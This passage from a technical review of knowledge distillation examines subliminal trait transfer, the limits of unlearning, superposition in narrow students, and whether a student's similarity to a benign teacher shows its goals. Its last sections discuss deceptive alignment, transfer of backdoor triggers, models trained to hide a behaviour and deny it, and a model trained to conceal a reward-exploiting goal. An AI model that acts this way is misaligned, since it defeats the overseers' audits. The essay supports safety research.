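The signal can be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, keeping only how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. These sequences still produced 40–92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. If an association between certain numbers and an animal comes partly from training text, two models could share it without sharing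 any weights.

In Pythia, the strongest cross-model effects mostly appeared after long training on numbers, which also damaged the students' ability to model ordinary language. At every point in training, the same-model student was ahead in 70 of 72 comparisons between students that learned from the same Pythia teachers.

#### On-policy distillation

With on-policy distillation, in which the students wrote continuations of ordinary text, the same-model advantage disappeared. Across ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student acquired a stronger preference than its control, and students that shared their teacher's base model had no consistent lead. In a wider set of models, which included several sizes and other families, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more than it did from a teacher built on its own base model.

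Much of this transfer is ordinary distillation. A teacher that loves bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability in many contexts, and a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities can learn the preference from them. Tang and colleagues tested a version of the method that uses only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they removed 43 animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply. Almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, but some remained when teacher and student had the same base model. This is what we would expect if shared starting weights help transfer, although other words related to the animal may still have been in the loss.

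### What carries the trait

Three proposals try to explain the mechanism, and they have different implications for how similar the student becomes.

#### A steering vector

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a single direction. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards some trait. The researchers measured the average shift that the instruction "You love cats" caused in the teacher's residual stream, and the shift that training on that teacher's numbers caused in the student's. The two shifts became increasingly aligned during training. When the numbers came from a teacher with no preference, the alignment stayed at about 0.1.

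Adding the student's shift to the original model made it express the trait, and resetting the student's activations along that direction removed more than half of the trait. Students acquired almost none of the trait when they were trained on numbers the teacher wrote with the direction removed. Across 16 animals, the preferences that steering could produce in a model tended to be the ones that students acquired. This also covers a case the theorem leaves out, where the teacher is given an instruction. The instruction does not change the teacher's weights, but adding a vector to a layer is equivalent to changing that layer's biases.

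This is the best evidence that a student can acquire part of the teacher's internal state. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the student's weight update to identify the trait. But Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found contrary evidence in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, where they compared teachers biased by an instruction with teachers biased by a steering vector. Students of the steered teachers learned the vector at the same layer where the teacher had received it. Students of the instructed teachers acquired the preference at least as well but showed little sign of the vector.

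The two studies may conflict partly because they looked for different vectors. Blank and colleagues used the shift that the instruction caused, whereas Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from prompts such as "Tell me about cats". This can't fully explain the conflict, because Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single vector directly on the instructed teachers' numbers, without choosing a direction in advance, and it failed to pass on the preference. They also used different models and put the vector at one fixed layer.

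Researchers also disagree about which training conditions produce subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and only with optimisers that scale each weight's updates separately. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also ties the effect to LoRA. However, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) reports it at every size of add-on matrix and when training all the weights. Tang and colleagues got it in Pythia-160M when training all the weights with plain gradient descent. The effect therefore seems to depend more on well-chosen settings than on LoRA.

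#### Compatible output layers

The student with a different $w$ in the three-weight example acquired the trait because it shared $a$ and $b$ with the teacher. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found the same thing in real networks. They used the digit experiment with extra outputs, and gave the student new random weights in one part at a time:

- With new hidden layers, the student still learned to read digits, provided there were enough extra outputs.
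- With new weights leading to the extra outputs, the effect nearly vanished.
- With new weights leading to the digit outputs, the student stayed at chance, however many extra outputs there were.

The student could even have one layer more or fewer than the teacher, or be a convolutional network, as long as it kept the teacher's output weights. The extra outputs are fixed measurements of the teacher's last hidden layer, so a student that reproduces them has to produce something like that layer. The digit outputs are then correct only if their weights fit the teacher's coordinates for that layer.

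Here the trait does come with internal similarity, at least in the last hidden layer. Two networks with nearly equal outputs can usually compute them from different last hidden layers by using different output weights, but these networks share their output weights. If there were at least as many extra outputs as hidden dimensions and the student matched them exactly on all inputs, its last hidden layer would have to equal the teacher's. The earlier layers could still differ from the teacher's.

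The result is less reassuring for large models, which use a single output layer for everything. Brockers and colleagues did not test language models, but suggest that models in the same family may have output layers similar enough for traits to pass between them. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this, describing language models as converging on similar output layers whatever their starting weights. When its experiment sent the trait through a fixed random output layer instead, transfer again depended on shared starting weights. Similar output layers may explain why Tang and colleagues saw traits pass between models that had little in common apart from similar tokenisers and similar kinds of text.

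#### The teacher as a random network

Hadley and Gultepe propose that the link between owls and particular numbers is a meaningless accident of the weights. On this view, the teacher acts as a random function from its bias to its numbers, and a student can recover the bias from the numbers only if it contains the same accidents. They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the link depended on meaning, the noise should have weakened it, but the transferred preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model.

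The noise experiment shows that accidental structure can carry a trait, which explains why sharing a model helps transfer so much. Hadley and Gultepe concluded that a shared start is required, but the Pythia and OLMo results have since contradicted this. Their experiment also covered only one kind of noise and about eight animals. Accidental and non-accidental links probably both exist, with the accidental ones adding most of the extra transfer when teacher and student share a model.

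### A shared trait does not show a shared mechanism

Subliminal learning can pass even hidden preferences from teacher to student, but this doesn't prove that distillation copies the teacher's internal computation. Most of these experiments measure the trait by the student's outputs, such as the probability of the word "dog". A student can raise that probability through its own features and circuits, just as it can learn to add without using its teacher's hidden layer. The trait also passes from Pythia to OLMo, although the two networks have different numbers of layers.

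The theorem doesn't show that the two networks end up close either, because it is only about the direction of a change. In Kitkana and Arora's experiment, an average cosine of 0.0075 was enough to teach the student digits, so nearly all of each update pointed in other directions. In the strongest cases, the student did have the same internals as its teacher, but it had them before training started, and the trait is a small change to that shared network.

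A trait that passes from teacher to student is at most loose evidence that the two share a base model. A preference that jumps from 1% to 50% after training on numbers the teacher generated suggests that they do, and two models with the same base will be similar inside for that reason. A gain of two percentage points is little evidence, since almost any pair of models could produce it.

### Abilities that stay behind

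If starting from the teacher's weights lets a student pick up the teacher's hidden traits, starting from random weights should prevent some of those traits from transferring. Bruce Lee and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2025 while studying unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. Unlearning usually suppresses the ability without erasing it, so a few steps of fine-tuning bring it back.

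The first experiment used an idealised case. One model had learned both wanted and unwanted material, and a second had never seen the unwanted part. The first model was trained to reproduce the second one's outputs, which is about the best any unlearning method could do. It then behaved as if it had never learned the unwanted material, but brief fine-tuning restored the ability much faster than a model without that history could learn it. A student with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, was about as slow to learn the unwanted ability as the model that had never seen it.

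The two students had the same teacher and differed only in their starting weights. Their outputs were nearly the same before the fine-tuning, so behavioural tests would have found little difference between them. The student that started from the teacher's weights kept the ability it had inherited, because nothing in the training data required removing it. This shows more directly than any similarity score that training a network to match outputs can leave its internals largely unchanged.

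Lee and colleagues then distilled models that had already been through unlearning. Randomly started students reproduced the suppressed behaviour and left the hidden ability behind. Since training from scratch is expensive, they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher,

$$\theta_S = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. This is nearly the same mixture that Stanton and colleagues used, with the opposite aim. They wanted a student close enough to find the teacher's solution, and Lee and colleagues wanted one far enough away to lose part of it. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing cost. Milder damage was cheaper to repair but made the ability easier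 to bring back.

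## How smaller students pack or drop the teacher's features

The randomly initialized students that Lee and colleagues trained didn't learn one of their teacher's abilities because their training didn't require it. A student with narrower layers than its teacher may also drop features because they don't fit. How many it must drop depends on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

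### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a network small enough to draw. Its input is a list of $n$ feature values $x_i$. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which sets how heavily the loss penalises errors on it. The network squeezes the $n$ values into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover them:

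$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Multiplying $h$ by $W^\top$ measures how far $h$ points in each of these directions, and $b$ contains a bias for each feature.

With five features and two dimensions, one option is to space the directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon. If each has length 1, neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31, and the others by cos 144°, or −0.81. Setting every bias to −0.31 gives these readings:

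| Active features (value 1) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the raw readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The bias cancels the two false readings of 0.31 and the ReLU removes the negative ones, so the only error is that feature 1 shrinks to 0.69. When features 1 and 3 are both active, each reduces the other's reading to 0.19. The bias takes these readings below zero, and the ReLU sets them to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each, so it reads 0.31 after the bias even though it is absent. A better readout would not help, because features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same $h$ as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62.

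Trained networks partly correct the shrinkage by making the directions longer. Lengthening them by 20% and adjusting the bias to −0.45 restores a lone feature of value 1 to 1. But a lone feature of value 0.5 still comes out as only 0.28, and the false reading of feature 2 grows to 0.45.

The pentagon is worthwhile only if such collisions are rare. At 90% sparsity, exactly one feature is active on 33% of inputs, and exactly two non-adjacent features on about 4%. Elhage and colleagues trained the network at several sparsities, with features of unequal importance. With dense features, it represented the two most important in a dimension each and did not represent the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions and dropped the least important. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

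### What a narrower student should keep

Suppose a teacher has a dimension for each of the five features and its student has only two. The same options apply to the student, except that a feature's importance is now how much it helps the student match the teacher's outputs.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Let each feature be 0 or 1, and active with probability $p$ independently of the other. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance $r$, which is less than or equal to 1. If the student drops the second and reads it as zero, the expected loss is $rp$. If it stores the two in opposite directions, it errs only when both are active, because they then cancel out, and the expected loss is $(1+r)p^2$. Sharing is better when

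$$p < \frac{r}{1+r}$$

Two equally important features should share a dimension if each is active less than half the time. A feature with a tenth of its partner's importance is worth keeping only if both are active less than about 9% of the time. So when features are active less often, the student can keep less important ones.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, solved a version with any number of features. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it gets:

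$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

This is 1 for a direction at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon. The capacities cannot add up to more than the layer's width. In their network, which computes a weighted sum of squared features, the best allocation is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

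with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. Here $v_i$ is the feature's importance, and $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the width. The kurtosis $k$ measures how much a feature's variance comes from rare large values. For a feature that is zero except for a fraction $p$ of the time, when it is $+c$ or $-c$, the kurtosis is $1/p$.

The table applies this formula to four features that are each active one time in eleven, so that $k$ is 11.

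| Width | Importance 8 | Importance 4 | Importance 2 | Importance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (teacher) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A student half as wide as this teacher keeps one feature as the teacher has it, makes two overlap and drops one. If the features were active more than a third of the time, $k$ would be below 3 and overlapping them would never help, so the student would keep the top two features intact and drop the others.

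Real features also tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that when two correlated features don't both fit, the network stores their sum in a single direction and discards the difference. A narrow student could therefore merge two features that its teacher distinguishes. DistilGPT-2, however, is as wide as its teacher but has fewer layers, so a lack of width can't explain the merged MLP or the greater reliance on single heads that Haskins and Adams reported in it.

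### A theorem about width, and its test

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, turn this reasoning into a limit on how well a student of width $d_S$ can do. If the teacher's features have sparsity $\alpha$, they say, the student can hold $F_S = d_S\, g(\alpha)$ of them, where

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

With the teacher's $F$ features in order of importance, the distillation loss can't go below

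$$L^* = \sum_{i=F_S+1}^{F} I_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$$

The proof assumes that the student keeps features strictly in order of importance and that its hidden layer is the main bottleneck, so later layers can't recover what the hidden layer drops. If $k$ is now the average number of features active at once, the loss reaches zero at a width of $F/g(\alpha) = k\ln(F/k)$.

The capacity formula comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and its estimates are generous. Sarkar and Deka say that it gives one feature per dimension when features are dense, but $g$ grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and never falls below 2.7. At 80% sparsity the formula allows six features in two dimensions, where the network that Elhage and colleagues trained kept four. The number of features a layer can hold also depends on how the features are read, as Shi,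 Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. An optimiser that searches for the sparsest explanation of $h$ needs a width that grows in proportion to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. A single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as $k^2$. A transformer's next layer applies a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so a real student may hold far fewer features than the formula predicts.

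Sarkar and Deka first tested the formula on the network from *Toy Models*, in 48 set-ups with 10 to 40 features. Predicted and actual losses correlated at 0.93. The accuracy of the predictions is unclear, because they report a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9% in the paper but a median accuracy above 93% in the abstract. The best results came at 99% sparsity, where the formula predicts zero loss at every width above one. The theorem states a lower bound, but they call the formula an upper bound when discussing this test.

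They then distilled Pythia-410M, which is 1,024 units wide, into five students with the same number of layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the teacher's middle layer to count its features and found 28,665, with about 218 active at a time. The observed loss is the KL divergence per token.

| Student's width | Features it should drop | Predicted loss | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
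| 256 | 21,773 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The predicted and observed losses are in different units, so Sarkar and Deka fitted a line between them. Multiplying the predicted losses by 8.97 and adding 0.623 reproduces the observed losses with an $R^2$ of 0.993.

I would not put much weight on that fit.

A smooth decline across five points is easy to fit. Sarkar and Deka also fitted a power law to the same losses, and it fits equally well ($R^2$ of 0.998, with one more parameter) but puts the constant at 0.13 instead of 0.62. They attribute the constant to the student's architecture, but the widest student has the same architecture as its teacher, so a copy of the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero. Its loss of 0.586 must therefore come from training. Training had also not quite finished,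 since another 10,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%. Parameter count changed along with width, from 18 million in the narrowest student to 405 million in the widest.

The feature count is also uncertain. The formula puts the capacity of a 1,024-unit layer at 27,568 features, but the autoencoder found about 1,100 more than that in the teacher's layer of the same width. Either some of those are not real features or the capacity is not a hard limit. The estimated critical width of 1,065 depends mostly on how many features the autoencoder keeps active, which its sparsity penalty controls. With 100 active features instead of 218, the estimate would have been about 570.

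Sarkar and Deka also trained linear probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or about sports. Probe accuracy on the narrowest student was within three percentage points of the teacher's for all six. They suggest that hundreds of features support each broad property and that the student loses mostly fine detail. They did not check which individual features the students had lost, so the theorem's central claim that features disappear in order of importance remains untested in language models.

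### Dropped features or blurred ones

Work on scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models grow, suggests that a narrow language model may not drop any features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a similar toy network on features of unequal frequency and used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped.

When feature directions overlapped little, the network stored the most frequent features cleanly and ignored the rest, and its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $1/i^{a}$, with $a$ above 1, this loss falls with width $m$ as $1/m^{a-1}$. When the directions overlapped strongly, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between two directions in $m$ dimensions averages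 about $1/m$, so the loss falls as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequencies.

Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with four families of open language models and found strong overlap. The fitted exponent was 0.91, close to 1. Their evidence comes from the models' output layers, with tokens used as a stand-in for features. Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that this evidence doesn't show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

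If language models are in this regime, a student half as wide as its teacher would keep all the teacher's features with about twice the interference. Its errors would resemble the false reading in the pentagon and appear mainly on unusual combinations of features. The losses of the five Pythia students can't distinguish this account from the theory of dropped features, because a constant plus a multiple of $1/m$ fits them with an $R^2$ of about 0.98, nearly as well as that theory does with the same number of fitted parameters.

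A student also has to compute features as well as store them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing $m'$ features takes on the order of $m'\log m'$ parameters and at least $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons, while storing them can take as few as $\log m'$ neurons. A student could therefore have room for a feature and still be too small to compute it. The bound applies to architectures that must be able to carry out any task in a family, so it doesn't show that a particular student is too small for its teacher.

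### Distilled networks that use fewer features

Two studies from 2026 found that distilled students rely on less than comparable networks do, and both attribute this to better selection rather than limited capacity.

*What Do Students Learn?* compared 20 ResNet-18 students with 20 ResNet-152 teachers and 20 ResNet-18 networks trained without a teacher, all on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The researchers took the 50 strongest principal components of each network's last hidden layer, grouped those that correlated across networks, and treated each group as one feature.

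| | Features used per image | Features shared with the teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 59 | – |
| Distilled students | 60 | 170 |
| Same-size networks without a teacher | 71 | 96 |

The students used about as many features as their far larger teachers. Undistilled networks of the same size as the students used more, so size alone can't explain the drop from 71 to 60. The researchers conclude that the teacher's probabilities act as regularisation, discouraging the student from fitting details peculiar to a few training images. Students also used more features than undistilled networks on some difficult images, which would be unexpected if they lacked capacity.

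But the researchers counted a feature as used if any of the 20 networks of that kind used it, so the counts do not describe single networks. Each network contributed only 50 components, so it can't have used 71 features on one image. Distilled students might therefore have a lower count only because they are more like one another, as Lanzillotta and colleagues found in their own image classifiers.

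Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, studied interactions between words in a prompt. Suppose $v$ is the log-odds a model gives the right answer, and the experimenter can mask words. The interaction between "green" and "hand" in "I am a green hand" is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

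If the log-odds are −1.0 with both words, −3.8 with only "green", −3.9 with only "hand" and −4.0 with neither, the interaction is −1.0 + 3.8 + 3.9 − 4.0 = 2.7. Nearly all of the two words' combined effect therefore comes from the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner. Interactions among more words are calculated with the same alternating signs. Wang and colleagues used 13 words per prompt, giving 8,191 interactions.

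One study applied six distillation methods to students from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families. After distillation, a few interactions were strong and most were close to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning did not have this effect to the same degree. The students' strongest interactions also became slightly more like the teacher's. For the smallest GPT-2 student, the overlap between its strongest tenth of interactions and the teacher's rose from 20% before distillation to 23–27% after, where chance would give 10%. The highest overlap for any student was 33%. The study reports no overlaps for a fine-tuned control, so some of the increase may come from training on the same data as the teacher.

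Interactions also depend only on a model's outputs on masked prompts, so they don't show how closely the student's hidden layers resemble the teacher's.

### Regularisation or lack of room

A student that uses fewer features may have learned to ignore unhelpful ones, or it may have been unable to fit them in. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the first explanation is more likely. If lack of room made interactions sparse, the smallest students should be the sparsest, but sparsity was similar across sizes. For GPT-2 students with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 billion parameters, the sparsity of interactions among five or more words averaged 0.54, 0.57 and 0.54 over the six methods, on a scale where 0 means that all interactions are equally strong and values near 1 mean that a few dominate. Penalising these interactions also made students of the same size sparser, and usually better.

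The crosscoder results of Yu and colleagues fit either explanation, because the teacher-only features their student did not acquire were mostly useless for its training task.

Separating the explanations would require training students at several widths, including some wider than the teacher, once on the teacher's outputs and once on ordinary data, then counting the teacher's features in each network separately. If narrow width causes the loss, both kinds of student should lose features as they get narrower, and the distilled ones should recover them once they are wide enough. If distillation regularises, distilled students should use fewer features than their counterparts even when they are wider than the teacher. Sarkar and Deka already have distilled students at five widths and a dictionary of the teacher's features. They would still need to train students without the teacher and count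 the features inside each student.

Linear probes would be the wrong tool for that count. Suppose a student stores two features in opposite directions of one dimension, and each is active 5% of the time. Shi and colleagues calculate in their survey that the best linear probe can explain only half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains about 95%. An experimenter using only linear probes would conclude that a narrow student had largely lost features that it still stores and its later layers can still use.

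## Whether similarity to a benign teacher tells us about the student's goals

The comparisons so far have mostly been about skills. Developers would also like to draw conclusions about goals, and to infer that a student is benign if testers found its teacher benign and the student works the way the teacher does. A goal here means whatever makes a model push towards some outcome across many different situations, and a benign model has no goal that its developers would object to.

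### Where the inference would matter most

The clearest example is iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems on work that people can't check directly. As the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, the process starts with a model, A[0], that performs at about a human level. In the amplification step, a person works with several copies of A[0], and together they can do more than either could alone. In the distillation step, a new model, A[1], learns to imitate the whole group. The person then works with copies of A[1], and the two steps repeat.

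After a few rounds, no person can judge the model's work without help. Trust in A[5] then depends partly on trust in the group that trained it, which included copies of A[4], and so on back to A[0].

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors gave the main reason to doubt that trust in a teacher carries over to its student. They argued that training selects a model for its behaviour on the training inputs, so the model can behave as intended on those inputs while having a different goal. It might even behave well because it has worked out that it is in training. Distillation on outputs selects the student in the same way. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats it as an open question whether an amplified system can properly oversee the model it trains.

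Looking inside the student to confirm that it computes as its predecessor does would give an overseer an extra check, but one poorly suited to amplification. A[1]'s teacher is a person working with several copies of A[0], and that group has no hidden layers to compare. The overseer could compare A[1] with A[0] instead, but A[1] has to do in one go what took the group many steps, so successful distillation should make it differ from A[0]. A near-perfect match might only mean that A[1] had learned very little.

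### What the inference assumes

Getting from "similar inside" to "same goals" takes five premises, and earlier findings cast doubt on each:

- The teacher is benign. But Lee and colleagues' unlearned models behaved as if they lacked an ability that brief fine-tuning brought back, so good behaviour in tests doesn't settle what a teacher contains.
- Its goals reside in something the comparison measures. But CKA can be 0.995 when the student lacks one of the teacher's two directions.
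- The match is causal, meaning that the matching parts produce the behaviour. But Han trained a student to a CKA of 0.999 with its teacher, and it was useless at predicting text.
- The match holds on inputs where different goals would lead to different behaviour. But another of Han's students scored 0.998 on text like its training data and 0.53 on another kind.
- The student's later layers use the representation as the teacher's do. But the hand-built networks A and C share a hidden layer, and A adds while C subtracts.

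If one of these premises is false, the similarity score is no longer evidence about the student's goals, though the student isn't necessarily dangerous. The students that Yu and colleagues studied did not acquire the features that only their teachers had, so the student could also lack whatever restrains the teacher.

Another problem with the premise about where goals reside is that a goal includes an attitude towards something, not just a topic. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes teachers told either to love or to hate cats, which then wrote number sequences for students to train on. Students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of their answers, and students of the cat-hating teacher did so in 39%, against 8% for the original model. Students did pick up the teacher's attitude for some other traits, such as the colour crimson. But in the tests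 that covered both attitudes, the students' representations of unrelated images moved towards the teacher's topic by about the same amount whether the teacher loved it or hated it. Comparing those representations would show that the student shared the teacher's interest in the topic, but not whether it loved or hated it.

Causal claims need controls as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which brain scans of a dead salmon showed apparent responses to photographs of people.

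The premise about inputs is the hardest to check, because a tester doesn't know in advance which inputs would make two goals lead to different behaviour. Song and Zheng describe an experiment in which the teacher had a backdoor and some of the distillation prompts contained the trigger. The student had no backdoor at first. It learned the harmful behaviour on prompts with the trigger, but it also began refusing more harmful prompts without the trigger, so ordinary safety tests would have shown it getting safer.

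### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose 10% of students end up with a goal that diverges from their teacher's, and 95% of benign students pass some similarity test. How much a pass tells us about a student's goal then depends on what share of divergent students also pass. The table compares two tests on 1,000 students: a weak one that 80% of divergent students pass, and a sharp one that 10% pass. All the numbers are invented.

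| | Weak test | Sharp test |
|---|---|---|
| Benign students that pass | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Divergent students that pass | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Chance that a student that passes is divergent | 80/935 = 8.6% | 10/865 = 1.2% |
| Chance that a student that fails is divergent | 20/65 = 31% | 90/135 = 67% |

Passing the weak test hardly changes anything. In terms of odds, the calculation is

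$$\frac{P(\text{divergent}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{benign}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.80}{0.95}$$

and the last fraction, 0.84, is too close to 1 to matter much. It would take 13 independent tests of this strength to lower the risk as far as one sharp test does, and only about half of the benign students would pass all 13. Real tests of one student would not be independent either, since they would tend to share blind spots.

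The difference grows over repeated rounds. If each of ten successive models has an independent 10% chance of diverging, the chance that at least one has diverged is 65% with no test, 59% if all ten pass the weak test, and 11% if all ten pass the sharp test.

These figures also assume that the teacher is certainly benign. If the teacher has a 5% chance of having a hidden goal, a student that copied it perfectly would have the same 5% chance, and a better comparison of the two could not lower it.

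For whole-layer similarity scores, the pass rate among divergent students is probably close to that among benign ones. Suppose the teacher's layer has two directions with variances 10 and 1. The student copies both and adds a third, which is active on one token in 10,000 with a strength of 10. This third direction might mark the situations in which the student would act on its own goal. Its variance is only about 0.01. If its activity is unrelated to the other two, the CKA between the layers is

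$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2+1^2}{10^2+1^2+0.01^2}} \approx 0.9999995$$

No similarity threshold could separate this student from a benign one, because ordinary differences between training runs are far larger than the difference between the two. If the student passed such a test, the risk would still be 10%. Testing on inputs that activate the third direction would help, but the tester would need to know which inputs those are.

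### The case for trusting a close match

The best case for inferring a student's goals from its similarity to a benign teacher relies on more than a single similarity score. Students that begin from the teacher's weights, or from the same base model, inherit most of their internal structure. If training then moves the weights only a little, the student has had little opportunity to develop a new goal.

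Research on persona vectors adds to this case. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that goes with a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. To find the vector, an experimenter prompts the model both to show the trait and to show its opposite, keeps the responses that succeed, and subtracts the average activations:

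$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations makes the model show more of the trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished model. The results were similar for Apertus-8B, which was trained on different data and uses a different tokeniser.

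If persona vectors are this stable, a teacher and student from the same base model probably share them. A tester could then measure both models along directions known to matter, so that a few strong but irrelevant directions don't dominate the score. The same directions might reveal goals that the student picked up by accident. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly more broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that differently fine-tuned copies of one model had converged on a similar direction for emergent misalignment, and that removing a direction found in one copy suppressed the behaviour in others.

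Another argument against a hidden goal is that it would use capacity the student needs for imitation. A student with a hidden goal has to represent the goal, recognise when acting on it is safe, and otherwise imitate the teacher. Training on a benign teacher's outputs doesn't reward this extra computation, and a small student has little spare capacity for it. Safety researchers often assume that sufficiently weak models can't deceive their testers. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) uses the term "trusted" for a model that its developers are confident isn't hiding anything, typically because it seems too weak to do so.

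### The replies

A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher is likely to resemble it internally, even if their goals diverge. The subliminal learning experiments showed that a shared start also makes it easier for traits to pass unnoticed, and Lee and colleagues showed that it lets abilities survive even when the outputs no longer reveal them. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) attributes hidden transfer between networks to the geometry of their representations and proposes monitoring CKA to diagnose it. On that view, a close match with a teacher whose goals are in doubt is a warning sign.

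Persona vectors have a similar limitation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a direction for evil in the base model, so every model built from that base probably inherits it. Finding it in a student therefore doesn't show whether the student is benign or malicious. A tester would have to measure how far the student's activations lie along the direction, and on which inputs.

The directions are also less universal than they first seemed. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares the directions produced by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on harmful code, medical, financial and sports examples. The code and medical directions had a substantial part in common, but the other five pairs overlapped weakly. That shared part had a smaller causal effect than the geometry suggested. A monitor built on the harmful-code direction could miss a student that was misaligned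 in some other way.

The argument that a student lacks the capacity for a hidden goal is weakest in amplification, where the inference matters most. There, each new model is supposed to be more capable than the last, so it should have capacity to spare. Even in a small student, a hidden behaviour may take little capacity. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), one set of small add-on matrices was enough to give a model a hidden behaviour, and a second set taught it not to confess. This worked in a 14-billion-parameter model as well as a 70-billion one. These models have a habit and a second habit of denying it, which is much simpler than working out when it is safe to misbehave, as Hubinger's deceptive model would. But a student with such habits would still be a problem.

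### Audits of models with a planted goal

To measure how often a test passes students whose goals differ from their teacher's, experimenters need models whose goals they already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found the objective.

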